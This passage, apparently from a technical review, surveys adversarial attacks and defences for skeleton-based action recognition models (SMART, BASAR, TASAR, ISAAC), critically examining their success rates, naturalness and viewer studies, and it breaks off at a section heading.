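*TASAR* retested SMART on newer recognisers and found an average transfer rate of about 12%. This is compatible with the 98% results because the retests limited every joint displacement to 0.01 and did not use 2s-AGCN as a surrogate for untargeted attacks. The paper attributes poor transfer to sharp loss surfaces. It plotted how the loss changed as a recogniser's weights shifted slightly, and the surfaces of skeleton recognisers were much more jagged than that of an image classifier. A change that fools one such recogniser may depend on details that another does not share. CTR-GCN had a smoother surface than ST-GCN and was generally a better surrogate, which is consistent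 with this explanation but does not prove it.

### The viewers and what they saw

To test whether people could see the changes, Wang and colleagues recruited 41 viewers aged 18 to 37, 34 of them men. They were graduate students and staff in science and engineering, and some researched human motion. This background may have made them better than most people at spotting strange movements, but the group is a poor sample of the public.

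The viewers saw only anything-but attacks on HDM05 and MHAD, not on the jittery NTU60. They therefore did not judge specified attacks, which may need larger changes, or the motions that transferred between recognisers, which all came from NTU60.

The main results probably also concern a single victim model. The draft, *SMART*, reports exactly the same percentages for 37 viewers, who saw only motions made against 2s-AGCN.

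### Choosing the label

In the first test, a viewer watched an attacked motion for six seconds, then chose between its true label and the one the recogniser had assigned. Each session had 100 trials. Viewers chose the true label 93.32% of the time, with 86.77% on HDM05 and 96.38% on MHAD. Guessing would have given 50%, so in most cases the attack had left the action recognisable.

According to *SMART*, the errors came from ambiguous motions and labels. For example, when the attack turned "hopping" into "jumping", some viewers chose "jumping". Viewers also confused waving one hand with throwing a ball. They might have made some of these errors with the unaltered motions, but Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison.

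This test is also the easiest for an attack to pass. A badly trembling figure can still be recognisably waving.

### Choosing the more natural motion

The second test compared SMART with three simpler versions of the attack. The first penalised only the l2 size of the joint displacements, the second added the acceleration term, and the third added the bone-length term instead. A viewer saw two attacked motions play together twice, for six seconds each time, then chose the more natural one or said they could not tell.

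Viewers liked SMART best, followed by l2 with acceleration, plain l2, and l2 with bone lengths. Preserving bone lengths without controlling acceleration therefore did not improve on plain l2. Still frames may help explain why the three simpler versions did worse than SMART, as all three show the spine bent in an unnatural zigzag. This can happen even when every bone is the right length.

The ranking supports using both terms together, but it only compares attacked motions with each other. Viewers could have preferred SMART's version and still found it unnatural.

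### Spotting any difference

In the third and strictest test, viewers saw two motions side by side and knew that the left one was the original. The right one was either an attacked version or the same original again, and viewers judged whether it looked different. Because differences are hard to see in fast movements such as kicks and jumps, Wang and colleagues also played the motions at a third of normal speed.

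Overall, viewers judged 81.9% of the attacked motions to be unchanged (80.83% on HDM05 and 83.97% on MHAD).

Wang and colleagues used the pairs of identical motions to screen out careless viewers. Most people recognised these pairs as identical nearly every time, and the data of anyone who did so less than 80% of the time was discarded. This removes people who answer at random or see differences everywhere, but not someone who always answers "no difference", who would score 100% on the identical pairs. Any such viewers would have raised SMART's result by reporting no difference for every attack. Including a few pairs with an obvious change would have identified them.

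### Comparing attacks at the same success rate

Attacks usually succeed more often when they make larger changes, so their visibility can be compared fairly only if their success rates are similar. Wang and colleagues compared SMART with CIASA and with an older attack from *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019), which they call IAA. IAA applies the fast gradient sign method and its iterative form to any data recorded over time, and has no terms for bones or acceleration.

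The limit on joint displacement largely determines how often CIASA and IAA succeed. Wang and colleagues adjusted it until both attacks did about as well as SMART on HDM05, erring on the low side so that the rivals could make smaller and less visible changes. All three attacks then fooled each victim at least 98% of the time. The share of attacked motions that viewers judged unchanged varied much more:

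| Victim | SMART | CIASA | IAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 90.00% | 90.00% | 87.5% |
| 2s-AGCN | 80.83% | 49.33% | 35.33% |
| HRNN | 42.22% | 32.22% | 36.67% |

SMART's clear advantage is on 2s-AGCN. On ST-GCN, viewers missed even IAA's changes in 87.5% of trials, so this recogniser seems easy to fool with changes too small to see. On HRNN, viewers noticed the changes in more than half of the motions from every attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that the recognisers' boundaries between actions may differ in shape, but leave the question open. Averaged over the three recognisers, 71% of SMART's motions passed as unchanged, below the headline figure of 81.9%.

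Most of the failures of CIASA and IAA came from broken dynamics, and IAA made the motion jitter most of the time. CIASA had its own smoothness term, so its poor result on 2s-AGCN is some evidence that matching the original motion's acceleration works better than reducing acceleration. But SMART and CIASA also differ in other ways, and Wang and colleagues had to write their own version of CIASA because no code was available. They had complained in the draft that the CIASA paper gave too little information to do this.

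The numbers of viewers also look small. Each session included 30 motions from each attack, and the three HRNN percentages correspond exactly to 38, 29 and 33 motions out of 90. That would be the answers of three people, although any multiple of three people would also fit. With so few people, SMART's lead on HRNN could be due to chance.

SMART's 80.83% for 2s-AGCN is the same figure that the draft gave for HDM05 before this comparison existed, so it may come from different viewers than the figures for CIASA and IAA. A difference in viewers alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

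### Larger changes can look better

Wang and colleagues took the trials from the second test in which viewers judged SMART more natural than plain l2, and measured how far each attack had moved the joints. Surprisingly, SMART had generally moved them further, and by more variable amounts.

Zheng and colleagues had already found that a change with a larger l2 norm could distort the skeleton less. The preferences in the viewer test fit that finding. Plain l2 ignores timing, so the small changes it allows can add up to jitter. SMART can move a joint further for the same penalty if the displacement builds up gradually and neighbouring joints move with it, because the accelerations and bone lengths then stay close to the original.

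The measurement shows that the size of a change alone is an unreliable guide to how natural a motion looks. It does not establish that larger changes usually look better, because it covers only trials that SMART won. Viewers in this test also did not see the source motion alongside, and they might have noticed a large but smooth displacement more easily if they had.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on displacement, such as CIASA's, is a poor way to hide an attack, because the right limit varies between datasets and a fixed one rules out large changes that viewers might have accepted. The draft, *SMART*, also suggests that there may be a set of changes that people cannot perceive, which future attacks could search. SMART does not search for such a set directly and still measures every change against one source motion. Chang and colleagues later objected that a motion can be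 close to a natural one without being natural itself.

### Why fast joints change most

Wang and colleagues also examined which joints SMART moved. They found only a few local cases of joints that the attack tended to move together, and no consistent pattern for particular actions. A clearer pattern was that the faster a joint moved or accelerated in the source motion, the further the attack displaced it. This pattern extended to other joints in the same limb, which normally move together.

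The recogniser under attack is a more likely cause of this pattern than the perceptual loss, whose position term penalises a 1 cm shift equally for a fast-moving hand and a still one. SMART follows the gradient of the classification loss, so it makes larger changes where they affect the prediction more. Wang and colleagues infer that recognisers rely heavily on fast-moving joints and are too sensitive to small changes in them. This dependence may also help conceal the attack, because viewers had trouble seeing differences in fast movements at normal speed.

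To make recognisers less sensitive, Wang and colleagues propose training them with noise added in the directions an attack would use, rather than equally in all directions. They also suggest describing actions in broader terms. For instance, a recogniser could identify a wave as one hand moving from side to side above the head, which stays true when the hand shifts by a centimetre.

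## Staying among natural poses, 2021 to 2023: BASAR and the motion manifold

SMART compares an altered motion only with its source, and none of its terms rules out an impossible pose, such as a knee bent slightly backwards. *BASAR* (Diao, Shao and colleagues, 2021) also requires the altered motion to stay on the motion manifold, the small region of all possible joint positions that natural human poses and motions occupy. Most random changes to a skeleton move it out of this region because they stretch a bone or bend a joint too far.

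For an untargeted attack, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x'} L(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad x' \in \mathcal{M}, \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

Here x is the source motion, x′ the altered one, L the Euclidean distance between them, M the manifold and c the label the victim assigns. In a targeted attack, c(x′) must equal the chosen label.

BASAR (Black-box Attack on Skeletal Action Recognition) also needs much less access than SMART, because the attacker sees only the labels the victim model outputs. Without a gradient, the attacker cannot tell which small change to the source motion would alter its label. BASAR therefore starts from a motion with the wrong label and moves it towards the source.

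### The search, step by step

To attack a wave, BASAR might start from a recorded kick. For a targeted attack, it starts from a random motion with the chosen label. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Explore at random.** BASAR makes a small random change at right angles to the direction of the source, so the search moves sideways along the boundary between actions. It leaves the easily noticed spine alone. BASAR tries five such changes at a time. If fewer than 40% keep the wrong label, it shortens the step by 10%, and if more than 60% do, it lengthens the step by 10%.
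2. **Step towards the source.** BASAR moves the whole motion a fraction β of the way to the source, giving x′ + β(x − x′). If the victim now gives the true label, it tries again with a smaller β.
3. **Project back onto the manifold.** BASAR converts the joint positions to angles and looks for the closest set of angles within human joint limits, while keeping the angular accelerations close to those of the source. It then rebuilds the skeleton from these angles with the original bone lengths.
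4. **Check the label again.** If the projection has restored the true label, BASAR moves back towards the unprojected motion until the label is wrong again.

The last step can undo part of the projection, because a skeleton halfway between two valid ones is usually invalid. For example, if the forearm points in different directions in the two skeletons, averaging its end points shortens it.

Projection is slow, so BASAR projects only every 100 rounds on HDM05 and every 250 on NTU60. The number of queries is a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because a system that limits queries could stop the attack. In their extended 2022 paper, Diao and colleagues report an average of 3,636 queries and four minutes for an untargeted attack on ST-GCN with HDM05. Targeted attacks on MS-G3D with NTU60 took 23,227 queries and half an hour each.

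### Success by construction

BASAR succeeded 100% of the time against every recogniser and dataset tested, almost entirely because of its design. The starting motion already has the wrong label, and BASAR rejects any step that would correct it. If a search meant to turn a kick into something close to the original wave made no progress, it would return the kick and still count as a success. The more useful measures are therefore how close the final motion is to the original and how natural it looks.

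By that standard, the victim models differed greatly. In untargeted attacks on HDM05, the average joint displacement was about six times as large for MS-G3D as for ST-GCN, and almost 90 times as large for SGN. Diao and colleagues suspect that SGN resists small changes because it receives the type of each joint as well as its position. MS-G3D uses bones explicitly, which may also help it resist them.

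Many untargeted attacks ended at the same few labels, whatever motion they started from. Attacks on ST-GCN tended to end at "jump jack" or "kick left front" on HDM05 and at "use a fan" on NTU60. These actions may share boundaries with many others, which would make them the nearest wrong label for many source motions.

BASAR builds on Boundary Attack, a method for images that also uses only labels. Both attacks succeeded every time. On NTU60, untargeted Boundary Attack changed bone lengths by an average of 235% against ST-GCN and 912% against MS-G3D, leaving the skeleton unrecognisable, while BASAR changed them by 4.8% and 8.1%. Diao and colleagues credit the manifold for this improvement, but most of it must come from other differences, perhaps the protected spine or the better control of step sizes, because BASAR changed bone lengths by only 5.6% and 10.0% with the projection switched off.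 The projection helped far more against SGN on HDM05, where it cut the average change in bone length from 39.6% to 9.6%.

### Are on-manifold attacks "rather common"?

Diao and colleagues count a motion as on-manifold if every frame respects the bone lengths and joint limits. They say that on-manifold adversarial motions are "rather common", contrary to a belief that adversarial examples exist only off the manifold. The share of BASAR's motions that passed the test varied from none to nearly all:

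| Victim | HDM05, any wrong label | HDM05, random target | NTU60, any wrong label | NTU60, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 99.55% | 56.98% | 4.68% | 0.63% |
| MS-G3D | 0.13% | 1.64% | 0.86% | 0.00% |
| SGN | 60.52% | 20.96% | 28.95% | 2.63% |

Only three of the twelve figures exceed 50%, and all three come from HDM05. The table disproves the belief that such motions do not exist, but they are "rather common" only for some recognisers on clean data. Newer recognisers show the same pattern. In the extended paper, 93.2% of the untargeted attacks on FR-HEAD and 45.0% of those on CTR-GCN passed on HDM05, compared with 10.8% and 2.2% on NTU60.

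Noise may explain part of the difference between the datasets. One bad frame is enough to fail the whole motion, and a Kinect recording may exceed the joint limits even before the attack. The pass rate of unaltered NTU60 recordings would show how much of the failure is due to the attack.

The shares also depend on the search method. When Diao and colleagues applied RayS, another label-only image attack, to SGN on HDM05, 60.8% of its motions passed without projection, compared with none of BASAR's. With projection, 94.0% of RayS's motions passed. BASAR may therefore miss many on-manifold motions.

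Wang, Diao and colleagues (2022) ran BASAR again in *Defending Black-box Skeleton-based Human Activity Classifiers*. The share for ST-GCN on HDM05 (90.55%) was similar to the earlier result, but the share for SGN on NTU60 (82.9%) was much higher than before. The share for MS-G3D was 5.1% or below in all these tests.

A motion on the manifold can still differ noticeably from its source. Diao and colleagues found that many on-manifold motions made to attack SGN looked natural on their own but visibly different from the original. Someone watching surveillance footage might accept such a motion, but would probably notice the change if they compared it with the original recording.

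### What the viewers saw

Diao and colleagues recruited 50 people aged 20 to 54, 88% of them men and 86% under 30, and used the same three kinds of test as the SMART study. The participants saw only untargeted attacks, which tend to need smaller changes than targeted ones, and only on the HDM05 dataset.

Viewers preferred the true label to the recogniser's wrong one 79.64% of the time, compared with 93.32% for SMART. The rate was 88.13% for motions made against ST-GCN, 83.33% for MS-G3D and only 67.47% for SGN. Viewers chose the recogniser's label in about a third of the SGN trials, so some of these attacks may have changed the action itself.

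The second test compared motions made with and without the projection. Viewers found the projected version more natural in 85% of cases, but this test also compared attacked motions only with each other.

In the side-by-side comparison with the source, viewers judged 89.90% of the attacked motions unchanged. Diao and colleagues point out that this is higher than SMART's 80.83%, but the two tests attacked different models. SMART's figure came from attacks on 2s-AGCN, while BASAR's trials were split evenly between MS-G3D and ST-GCN, and viewers had mostly missed even IAA's crude changes on ST-GCN. BASAR's test did not include SGN, which needed by far the largest changes.

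Viewers judged 94.63% of on-manifold motions unchanged, compared with 84.69% of off-manifold ones. Much of this gap may come from which recogniser was attacked rather than from the manifold. When the attack used the projection, nearly all the motions made against ST-GCN passed the manifold test, while nearly all those made against MS-G3D failed it. If Diao and colleagues sorted the trials by that test, they were largely comparing attacks on ST-GCN with attacks on MS-G3D, which also needed larger changes. "On-manifold" may instead mean every motion made with the projection, as it seems to in the naturalness test. That comparison would be fairer, but almost none of the MS-G3D motions in that group were on the manifold.

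### Valid poses, invalid motion

The manifold test checks each frame separately, so it does not measure whether the frames form a natural sequence. Someone could shuffle the frames of a recorded walk, and every pose would still pass.

Smaller faults can pass too. Suppose the elbow of a 25 cm forearm bends 2.3 degrees too far in one frame and 2.3 degrees too little in the next. The wrist swings about 1 cm to either side of its proper path. At 30 frames per second, this adds about 36 m/s² of acceleration, as in the earlier example of a shaking wrist. The bones keep their lengths, and unless the elbow is almost straight or fully bent, its angle stays well within the limits.

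BASAR does penalise such shaking during projection, by trying to match the source motion's angular acceleration. But while the joint limits are strict, the search can accept a worse acceleration match to stay closer to the unprojected motion. The reported on-manifold share does not account for acceleration.

Limiting each joint separately can still allow impossible poses. A shoulder angle and an elbow angle can each be possible but together put the hand inside the chest. The rules also don't cover balance, muscle strength or whether a planted foot slides. These gaps weaken the claim by Diao and colleagues that on-manifold attacks are "implementable", meaning that a person could perform them. The extended paper claims more cautiously that people could do so in theory, and that an attack on a real system would depend on its setting.

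Diao and colleagues chose hand-written rules because a learned model of motion would have needed separate training. Chang and colleagues later used a learned distribution of human motion instead.

### Training on both kinds of attack

Recognisers are usually hardened by adversarial training, which adds attacked motions with their correct labels to the training data. This often makes the recogniser less accurate on ordinary motions. In the extended paper, Diao and colleagues argue that this drop in accuracy comes from treating all attacked motions alike. On-manifold motions resemble extra recordings of real people and should help accuracy, while off-manifold motions are more aggressive and should help robustness.

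Their method, mixed manifold-based adversarial training (MMAT), minimises

$$w_1 L_{\text{unaltered}} + w_2 L_{\text{on-manifold}} + w_3 L_{\text{off-manifold}}$$

Each loss measures the recogniser's errors on one kind of motion, and the three weights add up to 1. One version takes its attacked motions from BASAR, with and without projection, and the other from SMART, with and without the perceptual loss. In the SMART version, "on-manifold" is a loose description, since the perceptual loss has no joint limits.

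All the tests used HDM05, because noise in the other datasets made the effect of on-manifold motions hard to judge. The results for ST-GCN, trained on SMART's motions and then attacked with 200 rounds of SMART, partly support the argument:

| Training of ST-GCN | Accuracy on unaltered motions | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.2% | 0.58% |
| TRADES (a method for images) | 85.8% | 65.83% |
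| Unaltered and off-manifold | 85.3% | 62.83% |
| Unaltered and on-manifold | 90.6% | 64.31% |
| All three | 91.0% | 62.33% |

The on-manifold motions clearly improved ordinary accuracy, but they also gave as much protection as the off-manifold ones, so the two types did not have the separate effects expected here. Combining them did help SGN, which kept 48.44% accuracy under attack with the full mixture, compared with 29.36% for on-manifold motions and 39.17% for off-manifold motions. SGN's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, at 93.9%.

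Training on BASAR's motions also raised ordinary accuracy, from 87.2% to 91.2% for ST-GCN and from 94.4% to 95.9% for MS-G3D. BASAR still succeeded against the retrained recognisers, but only by making larger changes. Without projection, its average displacement against ST-GCN rose from 0.10 to 2.07, and the change in bone length rose from 0.66% to 10.91%, changes that a viewer would be much more likely to notice.

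It is harder to tell whether this version protects against SMART. The reported accuracy of the BASAR-trained ST-GCN is 47.54% after 50 rounds of SMART and 92.63% after 200. A longer attack should not be easier to resist, and accuracy fell with more rounds for every other kind of training. These two figures may be attack success rates mistakenly reported as accuracies. If so, the recogniser resisted only about 7% of the 200-round attacks.

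### BEAT: a defence added after training

MMAT requires retraining the recogniser, which takes time and access to the original model. Wang and colleagues designed Bayesian Energy-based Adversarial Training (BEAT) to protect an already trained recogniser. BEAT leaves the recogniser unchanged and adds five small networks after it. Each network takes the recogniser's scores for the possible actions and adds a correction, and BEAT averages the resulting predictions.

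To train these networks, BEAT needs examples of altered motions. Most adversarial training uses the strongest examples that one particular attack can find. BEAT instead draws varied examples from a distribution around each source motion x with label y:

$$p(\tilde{x} \mid x, y) \propto \exp\{g(\tilde{x})[y] - \lambda\, d(x, \tilde{x})\}$$

The term g(x̃)[y] is the recogniser's score for the true label, and d measures how far the altered motion x̃ departs from the source motion x in bone lengths, positions, velocities and accelerations. Wang and colleagues treat d as a description of the manifold near x. Although d has no joint limits, it penalises tremors, which BASAR's frame-by-frame test does not. Like SMART, it measures everything against one source motion.

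BEAT is called a black-box defence because its user needs to know little about the recogniser's design. But sampling the examples requires computing gradients through the recogniser, so access to its labels alone is not enough.

On NTU60, BEAT greatly reduced the success of SMART, even when the attack ran for 1,000 rounds:

| Recogniser | Accuracy, before and after BEAT | SMART's success, before and after BEAT | SMART's success against TRADES |
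|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 76.81%, 76.45% | 100%, 62.99% | 100% |
| CTR-GCN | 82.90%, 82.77% | 100%, 73.16% | 100% |
| SGN | 86.22%, 86.07% | 100%, 40.10% | 100% |
| MS-G3D | 89.36%, 88.78% | 99.67%, 32.31% | 99.96% |

Across the three datasets, BEAT changed accuracy on unattacked motions by less than one point. TRADES usually reduced accuracy more and gave almost no protection from SMART on NTU60. But Wang and colleagues trained TRADES with attacks of only 20 rounds and small displacements, to keep the computing time comparable. Larger displacements made TRADES more robust and less accurate, though it never matched BEAT. BEAT was also faster to train, taking 8 hours for ST-GCN on NTU60, compared with 29 for TRADES.

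### How far BEAT's protection extends

Much of BEAT's protection comes from averaging the predictions of several networks. As Wang and colleagues added networks, the gradient of this average shrank towards zero, which left attacks such as SMART little to follow. SMART's success rate against SGN fell from 96.39% with one added network to 40.10% with five and 27.40% with seven.

A weak gradient can hide a recogniser's errors without removing them. To check for this, Wang and colleagues adapted SMART to average its gradient over several randomly altered motions. The attack's success rate rose by at most 3.5 points, which suggests that hidden gradients do not fully explain the defended model's resistance. The defence looks weaker against attacks that do not use the model's gradient at all.

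BASAR still succeeded every time against BEAT. It usually had to make larger changes, but often only slightly larger. Against ST-GCN on NTU60, the average change in bone length rose from 4.2% to 4.8%. On HDM05, BEAT reduced the share of attacks that stayed on the manifold from 90.55% to 78.36% for ST-GCN, but only from 88.8% to 87.9% for SGN. For these tests, Wang and colleagues also trained BEAT with stronger settings, which lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

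They left transferred attacks out of their main evaluation because success depends heavily on the surrogate. In the one case where transfer worked well, adversarial motions that SMART generated against 2s-AGCN fooled SGN 74.10% of the time without BEAT and 70.12% with it.

*TASAR* later tested transfer more thoroughly. Its attack, prepared on an ordinary ST-GCN, fooled an ST-GCN protected by BEAT 92.19% of the time on HDM05 and 97.98% on NTU60. The rates against TRADES were 3.92% and 12.50%. TRADES retrains the whole model, whereas BEAT keeps the original recogniser intact, so changes that fool an unprotected copy can still work. BEAT gave only modest protection even when the attack was prepared on a different design, reducing the success rate against MS-G3D on NTU60 from 64.60% to 52.34%. *Post-train Black-box Defense via Bayesian Boundary Correction* (Wang and Diao, 2023) continued BEAT's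 approach of protecting a classifier after training.

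## Less access and fewer joints, 2022 to 2025: what happened to naturalness

BASAR needs only the labels that the victim returns, but it uses thousands of them and can change almost every joint in every frame. Some later researchers did without queries, training data or labels, while others changed only bone lengths or selected joints. An attacker with fewer options may have to make larger or cruder changes to succeed as often, so these attacks are a good test of how natural the motion can remain.

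### Changing only the bones

The attack that Tanaka and colleagues presented at a 2022 conference leaves the movement alone and changes the body's proportions. Each bone gets one scale factor β, which stays the same throughout the clip. The attack keeps the base of the spine in place and works outwards, placing each joint j relative to its neighbour i:

$$\tilde q_j(t) = \tilde q_i(t) + \beta_{i,j}\,\big(q_j(t) - q_i(t)\big)$$

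A β of 1.1 makes a bone 10% longer without changing its direction. The attack adjusts only 24 of these factors on an NTU skeleton and 30 on HDM05. It finds them by following the victim's gradient for up to 50 steps, much as I-FGSM does. It keeps every β within ε of 1 and stops as soon as the label changes.

Constant factors can't add a tremor to a smooth motion, and they leave every joint angle as recorded. But the formula doesn't tie the left leg to the right, so one could grow while the other shrinks. Feet may also slide. If a walker's hips travel 70 cm while one foot is planted, making the legs 10% longer carries that foot 77 cm backwards relative to the hips, so it slips 7 cm along the floor.

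The attack's success depended heavily on the dataset. On HDM05, it fooled ST-GCN more than 70% of the time with ε at 0.1 and more than 90% at 0.2. On NTU60, the rates at the same limits were only a little over 10% and 20%. HDM05 has five performers, so the recogniser may have been trained on too few body shapes. Training it on randomly rotated skeletons cut the attack's success by about 20 percentage points at the 0.1 limit.

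The legs were the most vulnerable part of the body. Changing them alone fooled ST-GCN on HDM05 34.1% of the time at the 0.1 limit, compared with 14.4% for the shoulders, wrists and hands together and zero for the feet. Tanaka and colleagues explain that changing a long bone near the base of the spine moves everything beyond it. They suggest that a person could carry out the attack by covering parts of the body with clothing or wearing a fake arm extension. Nobody tried this, and the results suggest that the arms would be a poor target.

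Tanaka and colleagues describe the skeletons before and after the attack as very similar, based on their own pictures. When they let the attack run for all 50 steps, the recogniser's average confidence in the wrong label rose from 51.3% to 74.6% at the 0.1 limit, but the change became easier to see. The animation experiments by Harrison and colleagues don't show whether people would notice this attack, because they tested whether viewers notice a limb changing length as they watch. A viewer who has never seen the source motion has little reason to find slightly long legs odd, so the attack may do better on naturalness than on imperceptibility.

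### Attacking without the victim, its data or labels

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hard No-Box Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition*, gave up far more. Their attacker has only unlabelled motions, and so cannot compute the loss that guides I-FGSM. The attack uses similarity between motions instead:

1. **Train an encoder.** This network turns a motion into a list of features. It learns to give similar features to two altered copies of one clip, such as a cropped copy and a jittered one, and different features to other clips. Similar motions end up close together.
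2. **Find dissimilar motions.** The attack sorts the features into 120 clusters and ignores the ten nearest to the source motion, which may contain the same action.
3. **Move the joints.** The attack changes the motion so that its features move away from those of the source and towards the centres of the remaining clusters.

For step 3, Lu and colleagues designed a gradient that takes account of motion dynamics. An ordinary gradient treats frames as independent, although in a real motion the position of a hand in one frame affects where it can be in the next. They fit a simple model that predicts each frame from the one before, with A describing how strongly the two are linked. If g is the ordinary gradient, the new one is

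$$g'_{t-1} = g_{t-1} + A_t\, g_t$$

If A is close to 1 and the ordinary gradient pulls a hand up in one frame and equally hard down in the next, the two pulls cancel, so the gradient no longer pushes the hand to shake. Pulls in the same direction reinforce each other. A second-order version predicts each frame from the previous two, so it also accounts for acceleration.

To measure quality, Lu and colleagues added up the changes in joint position, bone length and acceleration between the source and the altered motion. They tested the gradient with I-FGSM and with MI-FGSM, a variant that carries over part of its direction from earlier steps. The table gives results on NTU60 with a displacement limit of 0.01, averaging the share of changed labels over six recognisers:

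| Method | Labels changed | Deviation from source |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 18.0% | 95.87 |
| I-FGSM with second-order motion gradient | 19.8% | 65.60 |
| MI-FGSM | 20.7% | 131.77 |
| MI-FGSM with second-order motion gradient | 23.0% | 90.93 |

The motion gradient improved both success and quality, so the two don't always conflict. Carrying over the direction raised success but made the motions deviate more. The deviation score adds quantities with different units and cannot distinguish a shaking body from one that has only shifted.

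Lack of access seems to have made the motions much worse. Lu and colleagues also applied their score to white-box SMART attacks on NTU60, which scored between 1.10 and 3.02. If the units are the same, even the best no-box motions in the table deviated over 20 times as much. This is likely partly because an attacker who cannot see the victim's label does not know when to stop. The no-box attacks all ran for 400 rounds, whereas a white-box attack can stop as soon as the label changes.

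Success rates also varied widely. On HDM05, the strongest no-box method changed 53.41% of MS-G3D's labels but only 3.59% of SGN's. For comparison, Lu and colleagues prepared SMART attacks on a surrogate trained with labelled data. The SMART attacks did better against all four recognisers tested on HDM05, reaching 86.95% on MS-G3D, but the two approaches had similar success rates on NTU120, the 120-action extension of NTU60.

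Lu and colleagues judged naturalness from pictures as well as from the score, but do not report asking viewers whether the motion looked natural. In the pictures, the clearest differences were in the spine, which MI-FGSM bent into a zigzag.

### TASAR: smoothing the surrogate

Diao, Wu and colleagues attribute poor transfer to sharp loss surfaces, so they designed *TASAR* to smooth the surrogate's loss surface and attack many slightly different versions of the surrogate at once. A change that still works when the surrogate's weights shift is more likely to fool a victim with different weights.

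Training many full recognisers would be slow, so TASAR makes its variants cheaply:

1. Keep the trained surrogate fixed and add three small networks after it, each of which corrects the surrogate's scores. BEAT uses the same idea for defence.
2. Train the small networks to stay accurate even when their weights shift in the most damaging direction. This flattens the loss surface.
3. Make 20 copies of each network with slightly different random changes to the weights. This gives 60 versions of the surrogate.
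4. Combine the gradients of all 60 and follow the result, keeping every coordinate within 0.01 of its source value.

This is a Bayesian approach, because it treats the weights as uncertain and samples several plausible sets of them. It worked as intended on ST-GCN with HDM05, where moving the input a fixed distance in random directions changed the loss about a third as much as it did without the added networks. For ST-GCN on NTU60, preparing the surrogate took 0.65 hours, compared with 5.7 for a fully Bayesian one. But all 60 versions share one frozen recogniser, so they cannot supply features it never learned.

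TASAR also borrows the motion gradient from Lu and colleagues, giving 80% of the weight to the ordinary gradient and 10% to each of the first- and second-order versions. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Diao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an early draft, reports that the motion gradient improved transfer in 20 of 24 comparisons. With ST-GCN as the surrogate, success against MS-G3D rose from 60.18% to 70.13% on NTU60 but fell from 24.46% to 14.48% on NTU120.

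The researchers built a benchmark of seven recognisers, three datasets and ten attacks. It includes MIG, an image attack that was the strongest rival overall. Every attack had the same displacement limit and 200 rounds. The average transfer rates on NTU60 were:

| Surrogate | SMART | CIASA | I-FGSM | MIG | TASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 6.39% | 6.52% | 13.23% | 27.91% | 38.82% |
| MS-G3D | 13.75% | 11.56% | 21.96% | 31.04% | 41.11% |
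| CTR-GCN | 9.85% | 10.09% | 24.68% | 37.38% | 46.44% |
| STTFormer | 11.02% | 10.41% | 15.72% | 19.94% | 32.71% |

Plain I-FGSM, which has no terms for naturalness, transferred better than SMART and CIASA with every surrogate, and did so on NTU120 as well. This suggests that keeping the motion natural reduces transfer, although the attacks also differ in how they search. TASAR itself limits only displacement, not bone length or smoothness. Targeted attacks remained difficult, with average transfer rates of 7 to 9% on NTU60.

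The draft presents the motion gradient as a way to stay along the motion manifold, but the published paper presents it as a way to disrupt the patterns over space and time that recognisers rely on. Neither version scores naturalness or reports a test with viewers. The published paper says people would not detect an attack that makes a recogniser label "throw" as "lie down" or "walk" as "cartwheel", but its only evidence is a few pictures.

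### ISAAC-K: changing the joints that matter

*Bones of Contention*, by Cao, Ye and colleagues, introduces the attack ISAAC-K, where K stands for key joints. As in BASAR, the attacker can query the victim for labels, but tries to use very few queries.

ISAAC-K runs the source motion through a surrogate, ST-GCN, and uses Grad-CAM to estimate how much each joint contributes to the label. It then changes only the highest-ranked joints, which stay the same in every frame. The attack is only loosely sparse, since it changes 18 of 25 joints in 3D data and 12 of 17 in 2D. It worked better than changing every joint.

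The attack then searches for the direction in which to move these joints. Every coordinate moves by the same amount, so the attack only chooses whether each one goes up or down. It starts with every coordinate going up, then tries reversing all of them, then each half, then each quarter, and so on. It keeps a reversal if the victim gives a wrong label at a shorter distance from the source. This search comes from RayS, the image attack that Diao and colleagues also tried on skeletons.

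Two constraints are meant to keep the motion natural. The first pulls joints back along their limbs to keep bone lengths within 10% of the original. The second uses cosine similarity to compare the changes in neighbouring frames, with a value of 1 if the joints shift in the same direction and −1 if they shift in opposite directions. As described in the paper, the attack picks the candidate with the lowest average similarity, which would favour the shakiest motion. The researchers presumably meant the highest, since their stated aim is smoothness.

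On NTU60 in 3D, ISAAC-K fooled six graph networks at least 99% of the time, using 20 to 38 queries on average. It also fooled two transformers, Hyperformer and SkateFormer, 89% and 88% of the time. BASAR needed 92 to 172 queries on the graph networks and succeeded 89 to 97% of the time. ISAAC-K still succeeded at least 97% of the time against the graph networks protected by BEAT. Targeted attacks, tested on 2D data, succeeded only 19 to 31% of the time.

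Part of ISAAC-K's advantage over BASAR comes from allowing a larger change to the motion, since BASAR normally uses thousands of queries to bring the motion closer to its source. For their comparison, Cao and colleagues changed BASAR to use their own displacement limit and counted any attack that took over 2,000 queries as a failure. They acknowledge that their changes made BASAR's motions much less natural.

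That change can be very large. The limit was 0.4, which is 40 times the figure in TASAR's tests, although the two papers may scale coordinates differently. If the unit were metres, a joint could move 40 cm. Many attacks need less, and one pictured example uses 0.17. Cao and colleagues chose 0.4 because a higher limit added little success and brought viewers' average naturalness rating below "neutral".

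### ISAAC-N: replacing the joints that do not

A recogniser should label "drinking water" correctly whether the drinker is standing or kneeling. ISAAC-N (N stands for non-semantic joints, which don't define the action) tests this by replacing the lower body with one that is sitting, crouching, kneeling or half kneeling. The replacement requires no victim model, surrogate model or queries.

On NTU120, replacement alone fooled MS-G3D 33 to 37% of the time but ST-GCN only 5 to 7%. The average over six recognisers was about 20%. If the label stayed correct, Cao and colleagues could also run their search on the new motion. Small changes to the lower body raised success to between 34 and 94%, and changes to all joints raised it to at least 97%. These additions require queries, so the attack loses its main advantage when they are used.

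The test used 500 randomly chosen motions, which presumably included some leg actions. Giving a kicking figure kneeling legs changes the action, so a recogniser that changes its label may be right. The result is more worrying for upper-body actions, because people do drink while sitting or crouching.

### Intercepted data and deliberate poses

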